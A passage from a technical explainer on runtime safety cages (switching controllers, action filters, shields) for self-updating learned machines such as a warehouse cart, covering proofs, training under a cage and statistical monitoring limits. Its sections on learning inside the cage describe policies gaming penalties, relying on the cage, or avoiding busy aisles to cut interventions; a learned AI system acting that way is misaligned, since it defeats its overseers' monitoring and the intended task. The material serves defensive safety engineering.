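with u also limited to what the motors and brakes can do. When acceleration is the only thing to choose, the answer is simply the smaller of the proposed acceleration and the permitted maximum. Suppose the cart is travelling at 2 m/s, 2.5 metres from a pallet, and the policy proposes to speed up by 0.5 m/s². The filter replaces this with braking at 1 m/s². If the policy had proposed braking at 1.5 m/s², the filter would have left it alone. When the machine can steer as well as brake, the calculation becomes a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

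The table gives the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each design permits at 2 m/s:

| Distance to obstacle | Switching | Filter with α = 1 | Filter with α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | no limit | 0 | 6 |
| 2.5 m | no limit | −1 | 2 |
| 2.0 m | no limit | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | −2 | −2 | −2 |

As α increases, the cart keeps its speed for longer but brakes more suddenly, so the filter behaves more like a switch.

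The filter will normally have slowed a cart below 2 m/s by the time it is 1.5 metres from a pallet. Suppose the policy keeps proposing full speed, and ignore the delays. With the switching design, the cart drives at 2 m/s until it is 1.5 metres from the pallet, then brakes as hard as it can and stops half a metre away, two seconds after passing the 3.5-metre mark. With the filter and α = 1, after the same two seconds the cart is 0.8 metres from the pallet and moving at less than half a metre per second, and it has never braked harder than about 1 m/s². It loses a little time, but the gentler braking makes a stack of boxes less likely to fall off.

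#### What the filter needs

The difficult part is finding a suitable h. Distance alone, h = d − 0.5, doesn't work because dh/dt is then −v, which doesn't include acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues give a similar example. The braking term connects the margin to something the cart can control. Extensions exist for cases where the control affects the margin less directly, but they make the mathematics harder.

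If a person is walking towards the cart, full braking no longer keeps the margin constant, so the function h must also allow for the person's movement, as the 3.2-metre limit did. More generally, the condition must hold for the worst disturbance within the stated bounds, not just for the expected motion.

Finding h automatically can make the filter too cautious. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of such methods, discusses one that restricts barrier functions to a linear form. This makes them easy to compute, but they have to forbid many harmless actions to remain safe.

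The filter also needs a fallback for when the optimisation has no solution. Suppose someone steps out from behind a shelf one metre in front of the cart while it is travelling at 2 m/s. The margin is −0.5 metres, and the condition requires braking at 2.5 m/s², which is more than the brakes are guaranteed to deliver. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. For the cart, the backup would again be full braking, which might not prevent the collision but would make it less severe.

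### Computing a shield from a grid

A *shield* works from a finite list of states and actions. Before the machine starts work, engineers find out which actions are safe in each state. They begin with every state that isn't harmful in itself, then remove any state in which every action might lead to harm or to a state already removed. They repeat the removal step until it removes nothing, and the remaining states are the safe set.

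The cart's problem can be modelled as a grid of 18 states, combining six distances to a stationary obstacle (0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 metres) with three speeds (0, 1 and 2 m/s). In each half-second step, the cart can hold its speed or change it by 1 m/s, which corresponds to braking or accelerating at 2 m/s². To be cautious, we assume that it moves at the higher of its old and new speeds for the whole step. Any distance below half a metre counts as harm.

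In the first round, the calculation removes three states: 1 m/s at 0.5 metres, and 2 m/s at 0.5 or 1.0 metres. In each of these, the cart gets too close within one step even if it brakes. The second round removes 2 m/s at 1.5 metres. Braking from there wouldn't cause immediate harm, but it would leave the cart at 0.5 metres and 1 m/s, which is one of the removed states. The third round finds nothing more to remove, so 14 states remain:

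| Distance | At 0 m/s | At 1 m/s | At 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | stay | unsafe | unsafe |
| 1.0 m | stay | brake | unsafe |
| 1.5 m | stay, speed up | brake, hold | unsafe |
| 2.0 m | stay, speed up | brake, hold | brake |
| 2.5 m | stay, speed up | brake, hold | brake |
| 3.0 m | stay, speed up | brake, hold, speed up | brake, hold |

This table is the complete shield. If the cart is travelling at 1 m/s, 2 metres from a pallet, and the policy proposes to accelerate, the shield blocks that action. The cart has to round down its measured distance and round up its speed to find the right entry.

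The coarse grid makes the shield stricter than it needs to be. By the formula, a cart moving at 2 m/s needs 1.5 metres to be safe, but the grid requires 2. A finer grid would reduce the difference but add more states. Steps of 5 centimetres up to 10 metres, and of 0.1 m/s up to the cart's top speed, give 200 × 21 = 4,200 states. Tracking the distance to a second obstacle multiplies this by 200, to 840,000, and a third brings it to 168 million.

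When obstacles can also move, an action counts as safe only if every movement the model allows leaves the cart in a safe state. Könighofer and colleagues describe the calculation as a game between the machine and its surroundings, which the machine wins if it never comes to harm. The best shield is *maximally permissive*, which means it blocks an action only if the surroundings could respond in a way that makes harm unavoidable.

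A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, while a *post-shield* checks the policy's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-shield is easier to add to a policy that somebody else built. A pre-shield leaves the choice among safe actions to the policy, which usually has more information about the task than the shield.

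#### Rules that a distance limit can't express

Shields can enforce rules about the order of events. One example in the survey requires a second signal to follow a first within five time steps. In the warehouse, a rule might require the cart to sound its horn before it enters a blind corner, or forbid it to enter a junction until another cart has left. To enforce such rules, the shield adds a record of the relevant past events to the state.

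A single shield can also supervise several machines. Könighofer and colleagues describe one that corrects unsafe combinations of actions by changing the actions of as few machines as possible. If two carts approach a junction together, only one has to wait.

When the surroundings are too unpredictable for any action to be completely safe, a *probabilistic shield* blocks actions whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. Researchers used this method on 31 Atari games with 43 safety rules, and the resulting agents were the safest available at the time. For the cart, someone would have to decide how small a chance of hitting a person is acceptable, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as the model's probabilities.

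If the full table would be too large, the shield can analyse just the next few steps while the machine is working. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that there is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes. The method therefore suits machines that can safely wait for an answer, such as a cart at a junction, but not a cart already rolling towards a person.

Finally, the shield needs the machine's correct state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway, with distance from the line divided into five ranges and heading into three. That gives only 15 states, so the safety calculation is easy. But a neural network estimates the state from camera images, and if it picks the wrong one, the shield applies the wrong rule.

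### Why the guarantee holds for every policy

The safe set, S, contains no harmful state, and every state in it has at least one safe action. An action is safe if it keeps the machine in S for the next step, whatever the surroundings do within the bounds of the model. The cage lets safe actions through and replaces any other action with a safe one.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the machine starts in S and is still in S at step t. If the policy proposes a safe action, the cage lets it through. Otherwise, the cage substitutes a safe action. In both cases, the machine is in S at step t + 1. The machine is therefore in S at every step, and since S contains no harmful state, the machine never reaches one.

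This argument does not depend on how the policy chose its action, so it holds even if the policy is different at every step. The proof therefore covers a cart that was retrained overnight, one that learns continuously, and one whose policy file was corrupted during transfer to the warehouse.

The three designs differ mainly in where the safe action comes from. A switching cage takes it from the backup controller, and a shield takes it from its table. An action filter works in continuous time, so its proof replaces the steps with the inequality for dh/dt, which keeps h from becoming negative. If the filter checks this inequality only ten times a second, engineers have to allow for the movement between checks.

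The proof depends on five conditions:

1. The machine starts in the safe set. Every restart counts as a new start, including one after an update, so the cage should check the machine's state before it releases the brakes.
2. The bounds in the model hold. The cart's brakes must deliver at least 2 m/s², for example, and obstacles must not move faster than the engineers assumed. The wet floor by the loading dock could break this condition.
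3. The sensors are as accurate as the engineers assumed. The proof is about the machine's actual state, but the cage has only a measurement of it. If a learned perception system supplies that measurement, the guarantee also depends on the perception system's errors, and those can change with an update.
4. The cage acts in time and has the last word. Its command must reach the brakes within the assumed delay, and no other software may override it. *Certified Control* makes a similar point about the arbiter between two controllers, which must be able to veto the main one.
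5. No update can alter the cage. This applies to its program, its limits, its model of the machine and any table it uses. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the cage on a separate processor that the update system can't write to.

Designers can have good reasons not to give the safety system final control in every situation. The F-16 system doesn't start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. The proof doesn't cover these exceptions, so engineers need another argument that the aircraft is safe during them.

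The proof doesn't show that the machine will be useful, either. If an update made the policy drive the cart at the shelves whenever possible, the cage would keep stopping it, and the cart would deliver nothing. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a cage as an additional source of confidence, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### Two demonstrations

*Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, a switching cage for a car that changes lanes in dense traffic. Its main controller learned to drive through reinforcement learning. The backup avoids other cars by choosing a velocity outside their *velocity obstacles*. Each car's velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if that car kept its current speed and direction. A verified switching unit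 monitors the car and decides which controller drives.

Chen and colleagues proved that the design is correct. In their simulations, the car stayed safe even when the learned controller would have led it into danger, and it didn't lose performance. The backup probably helped performance because it can steer through traffic, whereas a backup that could only brake would have interrupted the lane change. But a backup that has to predict other cars depends on more assumptions than one that only has to stop.

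In the second demonstration, an aircraft steers itself along a runway or taxiway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A conventional program then steers. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

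Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes the cage that a team led by the aerospace company Collins built around this network. It has three independent ways to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline:

- The preferred one calculates the distance from GPS velocity.
- A conventional vision program looks for the painted line. The cage uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also to correct the GPS position.
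- An inertial system calculates the distance from acceleration when neither of the others is available.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. The cage then commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on both its current position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the aircraft can resume normal speed. The team generated the selector and the decision program from formal specifications, along with proofs of their correctness.

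To test the cage, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One had seen only morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another had seen only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened, and Cofer reports that the system remained safe. This is good evidence for a self-updating machine, because a network trained on the wrong data is much like a bad update. But the test covered only a few known defects and didn't measure how often the cage would fail.

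Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tried a different kind of monitor on the same task. Their simulated Cessna taxied at 5 m/s, and they counted it as off the runway at 10 metres from the centreline. They worked out the states from which the network would eventually steer it off the runway in the morning, evening and night, under clear and overcast skies. Then they trained a second neural network to recognise camera images from those states and trigger a fallback controller.

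This monitor can detect some trouble earlier than a simple position check, but it was trained on the failures of one network. Chakraborty and colleagues warn that retraining the steering network can create new kinds of failure, so engineers have to repeat the process. Cofer's position monitors avoid this problem because they compare the aircraft's position with the runway and don't depend on how the network fails. That is a strong reason to prefer them if the steering network will change often.

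### Choosing a design

| | Switching | Action filter | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | a backup that works from anywhere in the safe set | a margin function h and a model of how actions change it | a finite model of the machine and its surroundings |
| How it intervenes | late and abruptly | early and gradually | by blocking or replacing individual actions |
| Main cost | chatter and time in backup mode | finding h, and slower approaches | too many states in large problems |
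| Where it fits best | machines with a simple way to become safe | smooth movement near people or fragile goods | separate choices, ordered events and groups of machines |

Choosing a switch or a filter may make little difference to where the machine can go. Hobbs and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of a vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, with the controller updating ten times a second. Both kept the vehicle within similar regions, although the filter was slightly more cautious. They differed mainly in how the vehicle behaved near the limit and in what the engineers had to supply.

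If the machine can safely stop and occasional hard braking is acceptable, switching is usually the best first choice. It is the easiest design to explain to the people who work next to the machine, and engineers can test the backup separately. A filter is worth the extra mathematics if the machine spends much of its time near its limits. With a switch, for example, a cart that often approaches packing benches would brake hard many times a day. A shield suits decisions that are few and distinct, such as which cart may enter a junction.

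The warehouse could use all three. A shield could decide which carts enter a junction, and a filter could control how fast each cart approaches people and pallets. A separate emergency brake, with its own distance sensor, could take over at 1.5 metres. The filter would normally slow the cart well before that point, so engineers should investigate every time the brake activates.

Several cages on one machine can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and enter a forbidden area. One existing design deals with the most critical danger first, so it might avoid the ground by flying into the forbidden area. A combined cage could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would take longer to develop and cost more. On the cart, the emergency brake should overrule the junction shield, even if this leaves the cart standing in the junction. The shield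 then has to account for the possibility that a cart stops there, and keep other carts out until that cart has moved.

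## Learning inside the cage

A cage protects a cart that is still learning, but it also changes the experience the cart learns from. Whenever the cage overrides the policy, the outcome comes from an action the policy didn't choose. Developers have to decide how the learning software should treat these overrides. Depending on their choice, the cart may become more careful, or it may come to rely on the cage to brake.

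### Which action the learner records

Reinforcement learning works from a log in which each entry contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. When the cage intervenes, there are two actions to record, the one the policy proposed and the one the cart carried out.

Take the cart from the action-filter example, travelling at 2 m/s, 2.5 metres from a pallet. The policy proposes to speed up by 0.5 m/s², and the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. Suppose the cart earns a reward of 1 for this moment because it is making progress. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, distinguish four ways to record it:

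| What the log contains | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| the proposed action | +0.5 | 1 |
| the action carried out | −1 | 1 |
| the proposed action, with a penalty | +0.5 | 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 |
| both | +0.5 and −1, as separate entries | −1.25 and 1 |

The penalty here is the square of the difference between the two actions, which is 1.5² = 2.25.

Recording only the proposed action can teach the cart to rely on the cage. In the log, speeding up towards a pallet is followed by gentle braking and a reward. Any other proposal above −1 would have had the same result, so the cart doesn't learn to prefer braking. A cart rewarded for quick deliveries also earns more by going fast in open aisles, so it can do very well by proposing top speed everywhere and leaving the cage to slow it down.

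If the log contains only the action carried out, it correctly shows what braking does in this state. But it has no entry for speeding up there, because the cage never allows it. The learner has to estimate the value of speeding up from other situations, and if the estimate is too high, the policy will keep proposing it because the intervention doesn't correct the estimate. On-policy learning methods also assume that the current policy chose every action in the log, and Krasowski and colleagues advise against giving them the cage's actions as if they were the policy's own.

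The penalty lets the system distinguish proposals the cage replaces from those it accepts, so the system can learn caution. In a simulation of a small drone, Krasowski and colleagues compared the four choices across five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. Recording the action carried out helped when the cage chose the nearest safe action but hurt when it substituted a random safe one, perhaps because the random action was often one the policy would rarely have chosen.

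A policy can also learn from interventions without an explicit penalty in the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores both the proposed action and the filter's output, and adjusts the policy by calculating how a small change in the proposal would change the output. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy adapts to the filter by training with it in place, and the reward contains no safety term. The method also keeps old records of unsafe and near-unsafe situations so that its safety components don't forget them as the policy changes. Because it trains the filter on those records too, a warehouse that adopted this method would have to freeze the filter before the cart went into service, or updates could alter the cage.

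### How large the penalty should be

A fixed penalty is the same for every proposal the filter overrides. If the filter requires braking at 1 m/s², a proposal to brake at 0.9 m/s² is penalized as much as a proposal to speed up at 0.5 m/s². If the penalty is instead the squared difference between the proposed and required accelerations, it is 0.01 for the first proposal and 2.25 for the second, so the policy reduces its penalty with every step toward the required braking.

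Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured what different penalties do to a simulated drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight, but the permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so it couldn't follow the course perfectly without breaking a limit. The maximum score was 250. They tested each trained policy with the filter and then without it:

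| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The first row shows the effect of adding a cage after training. The policy had learned to fly without one, and its score fell by a tenth when the filter began to override it.

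The policies in the next two rows had the best scores with the filter but could barely follow the course without it. They depended on the filter because they had learned to control the drone and filter together, rather than the drone alone.

At a weight of 10, the drone scored the same on average with and without the filter, and less than 2 per cent below the best score. But without the filter, every policy still broke the limits, although those trained with larger penalties did so less often. An engineer who looked only at the scores might wrongly conclude that the filter was no longer needed.

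Larger penalties can also make a machine overly cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), a simulated running robot became safer as the penalty rose, but its performance fell. With a very large penalty, the warehouse cart might earn the most reward by staying at its charger, where the cage never has to intervene. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail altogether in this way, because the learner may learn to collect reward without doing the intended task.

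### Using interventions as training examples

The system can also learn from an intervention by treating the cage's action as the correct answer. In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) tried this on a simulated car, two years before the highway cage described at the start.

They trained two neural networks to control the car's speed by imitating a simulated driver who kept two seconds behind the car in front. The training data covered two hours of driving on dry roads, with no emergency braking. One network had three layers of 50 neurons. They deliberately made the other weak, with a single layer of ten, so that the cages would have to intervene. The two cages used time headway and time-to-collision, as in the later study.

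In ordinary driving, both networks kept close to the two-second gap. The cages didn't intervene, even on slippery roads that neither network had encountered in training. The difference appeared when the car in front braked hard, which happened about once an hour. The larger network coped, but the smaller one began to slow down and then accelerated until it crashed. Each version drove for ten hours:

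| Network | Crashes | Actions overridden | Shortest headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, with cages | 0 | 0 | 1.74 s |
| Smaller, without cages | 6 | – | 0 s |
| Smaller, with cages | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s |
| Smaller, retrained, with cages | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s |

The cage overrode 360 actions, which lasted only 14.4 seconds in total, and prevented every crash. For the last row, the team added the interventions to the training data and trained the smaller network for another 100,000 steps. Ordinarily a human expert would have to label the situations in which the network went wrong. Here the cage labelled them automatically, but only where it had intervened.

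Interventions fell by 45 per cent, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. The manoeuvres were random, and the team reports one ten-hour test per version. The team also didn't give a second copy of the network the same amount of extra training on the old data, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional training steps. Because the retrained network drove only with its cages, the experiment can't show whether it would still have crashed without them.

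A cage's corrections are also of limited use as training examples, because the cage applies only the minimum braking needed. If the cart must brake at 1 m/s² or more to stay within the limit, ordinary imitation training treats 0.9 and 1.1 as equally good approximations of 1, even though only 1.1 is safe.

In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) found a similar problem with a simulated racing car. Their expert driving program broke the track limits in 31 of 120 runs, and adding a filter prevented all the violations. They then trained networks to imitate the expert and tested them without a filter. Networks that imitated the unfiltered expert broke the limits in 55 of 360 runs, and those that imitated the filtered expert broke them in 24 of 360.

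Cao and Borrelli's remedy was to alternate ordinary imitation with extra training steps that pull the network's proposals towards the nearest safe action. This reduced violations to 7 in 720 runs, and the car was as fast as with plain imitation. Much of the benefit came from the data. As the network became safer, it encountered different situations during training, which became its later examples. When Cao and Borrelli used plain imitation to train new networks on data from one such training run, the new networks broke the limits in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 of 360 for networks trained on data from an ordinary training run. For the warehouse, this suggests that a month of careful driving may provide better training data for the next release than a month of rescues.

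### Abrupt and gradual intervention

Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The actor improves by moving towards actions with higher estimates. A cage that switches abruptly to a backup controller can disrupt this process. Once the cart is 1.5 metres from a pallet, the cage makes it brake fully, whether the actor proposed speeding up or slowing down a little. The critic gets the same outcome for both proposals, so the actor can't learn which was better.

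A team led by a different Cao (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. They used CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole. The cart had to stay within half a metre of the centre, and the pole within 45 degrees of upright. The backup controller always steered towards the centre. The learned policy had to hold the cart at a target 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre, and the task conflicted more with the backup controller when the target was farther away.

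With abrupt switching, interventions became less frequent at first. But for the two targets away from the centre, their frequency stopped falling after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's errors rose sharply. The policy stopped improving and the cage kept intervening.

The alternative, which the team calls AutoSafe, blends the two controllers:

action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × backup action

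The weight λ depends on the remaining safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The number p determines how late the backup takes over, and the system learns p along with the policy. With half the margin left, the backup has 38 per cent of the weight if p is 1, but less than 1 per cent if p is 10. If the warehouse cart used this method with λ = 0.38, a backup that brakes at 2 m/s² and a policy that proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², it would brake at 0.45 m/s². If the policy proposed to hold its speed instead, the cart would brake at 0.76 m/s². Because the proposal still affects the braking, the system can learn which proposal was better. Blending also reduces the random variation the policy uses to explore, so the cart experiments less as it gets closer to danger.

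With blending, the CartPole policy kept improving at all three distances and relied less on the backup over time. In the main comparison, blending scored 477.7 on average over five runs, against 384.5 for abrupt switching, and neither method broke a safety limit. On a simulated drone, blending scored 740.8 and abrupt switching 17.5, but abrupt switching did slightly better in a simulation of blood-sugar control. The team also trained a real CartPole system with blending, and the backup's share of control fell as the policy learned.

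Abrupt cages may not always prevent learning. The CartPole reward had no penalty for interventions, which is the remedy that worked for Krasowski and for Pizarro Bejarano. The conflict also came partly from the choice of backup, which kept pulling the cart away from a target 0.2 metres from the centre, even though that is well within the permitted half metre. In the warehouse, a backup that stops the cart where it is should interfere less with learning than one that sends it back to its dock.

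Since the system learns p, an update could make the backup take over later. AutoSafe limits this risk with a fixed trigger that gives the backup full control at the edge of the safe region, whatever the value of p. The warehouse should put that trigger in the protected cage and treat the blending as part of the policy. It should also leave room beyond the trigger, because when Cao and colleagues set it at the very edge of the region, the simulated drone and a four-legged robot each broke a limit about once per run on average.

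### Whether the policy should become safe by itself

Researchers disagree about whether a caged policy should learn to be safe without the cage or may depend on it permanently. Cao and Borrelli favour making the policy safer. They argue that an unsafe policy causes frequent or large interventions, which can push the machine far from its intended course because a filter puts safety before the task.

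A policy that needs the cage less often also makes cage failures rarer, even if the cage itself is no more reliable. Suppose a cage fails once in every million times it is needed, and the warehouse has 50 carts. If each cart needs the cage 100 times a day, the warehouse can expect a failure about every 200 days. If each cart needs it once a day, the expected interval is about 55 years.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that supports relying on a safety filter permanently. The proof concerns a perfect filter, one that is maximally permissive like the best shield. This filter leaves an already safe policy unchanged, so the best result with the filter is at least as good as that of the best safe policy. It can't be better, because everything the machine does through the filter is also safe. A learner that finds the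 best policy with the filter in place therefore does as well in the long run as the best safe policy, and its reward needs no safety term.

They tested the idea on a simulated car with two driving tasks. A filter that simulated the backup manoeuvre before allowing each action prevented all violations during training, and the resulting policies did at least as well as those trained without a filter. A filter that used a neural network's estimate of safety instead allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter.

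Real cages don't fully meet the proof's conditions. The coarse grid shield, for example, is stricter than necessary, so it may rule out the best safe behaviour. The proof also assumes that the surroundings and the filter stay the same, but warehouse managers move shelves and tighten limits. The proof doesn't require the policy's proposals to be sensible, so a policy that always proposes top speed can count as optimal if the filter turns its proposals into the right actions.

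*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. If an operator later tightens a limit, the policy will have been trained under the old one, and the filter will probably intervene more often until the policy adapts.

A self-updating system should keep its cage, because any cautious behavior the policy has learned is stored in parameters that the next update will change. Even Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback, because their guarantees cover only the states used in training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter even from policies trained with penalties, and Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield guarantees safety only while it is in use.

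The remaining question is how much performance to give up for fewer interventions. In the drone experiment, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 lowered the score by less than 2 per cent and removed most of the visible dependence. That would be a good tradeoff in a warehouse full of people.

### Signs of stalled or dependent learning

Learning has probably stalled if interventions level off while the cart's results stop improving. Rising critic errors at the same time are a further sign, as in the CartPole experiment. Some interventions are unavoidable because people will always step out from behind shelves, so engineers should look at where and why interventions happen. If the cage stops the cart in front of the same fixed pillar every day, the policy isn't learning from being overridden.

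Dependence is harder to notice because the cart may be working well. The most direct test is to run the policy in simulation with and without the cage and compare the score and the number of violations. Engineers should never try this on the warehouse floor.

They can look for other signs in the cart's records, provided the log keeps both the proposed action and the one carried out, even if the learner uses only one of them. Suppose the cage intervenes 40 times a day in both March and April, but the average correction grows from 0.2 to 1.5 m/s². The policy's proposals have moved much further from what is safe, even though the count is the same. Proposals to drive at top speed right up to an obstacle would be another warning.

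A drop in interventions can be misleading too, especially if the reward penalises them. The cart may have become more careful, or it may be avoiding the busy aisles and leaving those deliveries to other carts. Engineers can tell the difference by checking whether it still makes as many deliveries to the same places.

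## Setting performance limits and detecting when they are crossed

Recording the cart's interventions and dropped loads protects people only if the operator has decided in advance how many to allow and what happens if the cart exceeds that limit. A self-updating system may also replace a policy before the operator has seen enough runs to judge it.

### Writing a limit in four parts

A usable limit names a measure, a threshold, a window and a response. The window is a period of time or a number of runs. The response can be to alert someone, restrict the machine, revert to an earlier policy or stop. The warehouse might write these limits for its cart:

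| Measure | Threshold | Window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the cage intervened | more than 10 | last 100 runs | alert the shift supervisor |
| Loads that shifted or fell | 2 | last 50 runs | restrict speed to 1 m/s |
| Runs in which someone had to step out of the way | more than 15 | last 500 runs | revert to the previous policy |
| Contact with a person | 1 | any run | stop |

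Many organisations lack some of these parts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises workshops held by the US standards institute NIST. Participants asked how to establish a performance baseline and how far a system may deviate from it before someone steps in. They were also unsure what the plan was after a monitor detected something odd.

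The operator has to be able to measure performance soon enough to act on the result. A fallen load is obvious, but a packer jumping aside goes uncounted unless someone sees it or a camera records it. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to score a deployed system are often late, expensive or never available.

Web companies have used limits of this form for years. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* sets a reliability target for a service, which implies a budget of permitted errors. If the service exceeds its budget over four weeks, the team halts almost all changes and releases. In an example from Google Cloud, the team first receives an automated alert, then asks the developers for help, and blocks releases only if the 30-day budget runs out before anyone has found the cause.

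Halting changes is a useful response for a self-updating machine too. The cart can keep working while its policy stays fixed, which gives the operator time to find out what is wrong. But a change in the error rate is harder to detect in a warehouse, because a cart makes far fewer runs than a website handles requests. If a website allows errors in 0.1 per cent of 10 million requests, its budget is 10,000 errors, and a real change in the error rate shows up clearly. The same percentage of a cart's 2,000 runs in four weeks is two failures, and a cart with nothing wrong could have three by chance.

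### How much evidence a limit needs

Suppose the operator wants 95 per cent confidence that the cart drops its load in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the operator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A handy approximation is that n clean runs bound the failure rate at 3/n.

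A cart that makes 500 runs a week needs six weeks to complete 3,000 runs. If it updates itself every week, each policy is replaced after 500 runs. Even 500 runs without a failure would show only that the policy's failure rate was below about 0.6 per cent, or 1 in 167.

Six weeks is also the best case, because a single failure raises the number of runs the operator needs for the same confidence to about 4,740. Even a good policy will often fail during the test. A policy that drops a load once in 2,000 runs on average is twice as good as required, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without dropping anything.

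The warehouse could pool runs from its carts. Fifty carts with the same policy would make 3,000 runs in less than a day, but a bad update would then reach all fifty at once. Pooling also works only while the carts share a policy, and carts that learn individually soon have different ones. One day's runs also cover only that day's conditions, so 3,000 clean runs on a dry day are weak evidence of how the carts will perform in wet weather.

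The operator may not be able to count the old policy's runs as well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test evidence must come from the same version of the software, and that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible with machine-learning components.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. Their example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. They combine the record of safe driving with a few stated beliefs, and assume the least favourable case those beliefs allow. One belief, held with 90 per cent confidence, is that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 clean summer runs, their method gives 84.4 per cent confidence that the failure rate is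 below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter runs raises this to 89.9 per cent, which makes those winter runs worth about 120 summer runs.

That saving is modest and depends on the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. When the season changes, weather and traffic statistics can support this belief. When a policy retrained itself last night, the operator doesn't know whether the new version is worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, although *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the same family of methods to new versions of an autonomous vehicle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which a staged deployment contains early risk while evidence from safe operation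 accumulates.

The simplest remedy is to update less often. If the warehouse's operators can't accept that, they need to track events that happen more often than failures, and they need a way to react before the window is full.

### Checking after every run

The third limit in the table allows 15 runs in 500 in which someone has to step out of the way. Suppose the normal rate is 1 per cent, and an update raises it to 6 per cent. The count would typically take more than 200 runs to cross the limit, because the 500-run window would still contain many good runs from before the update.

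A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, can react sooner. It keeps a running score that rises with each bad run and falls a little with each good one. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, describes a version for pass-or-fail results, which Sandia National Laboratories uses to monitor the production of an electronic part. After run t, the score is

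Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

where x is 1 for a bad run and 0 for a good one, and r is a small number chosen in advance. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold H.

Crowder gives a simulated example with r = 0.04 and H = 1, in which the failure rate rises from 1 to 6 per cent after item 100. If the items were runs of the cart, the chart would develop like this:

- Run 62 is bad, and the score rises from 0 to 0.96. The next 24 runs are good and bring it back to 0.
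- Run 123 is bad, and the score is 0.96 again.
- Eight good runs reduce it to 0.64.
- Run 132 is bad. The score rises to 1.60, and the chart raises an alarm.

With these settings, the chart raises an alarm whenever two bad runs occur within 25. Changing r changes that span. The averages below follow from the formula, with H fixed at 1:

| r | Alarm after two bad runs within | Runs until a false alarm, at 1 per cent | Runs until detection, at 6 per cent |
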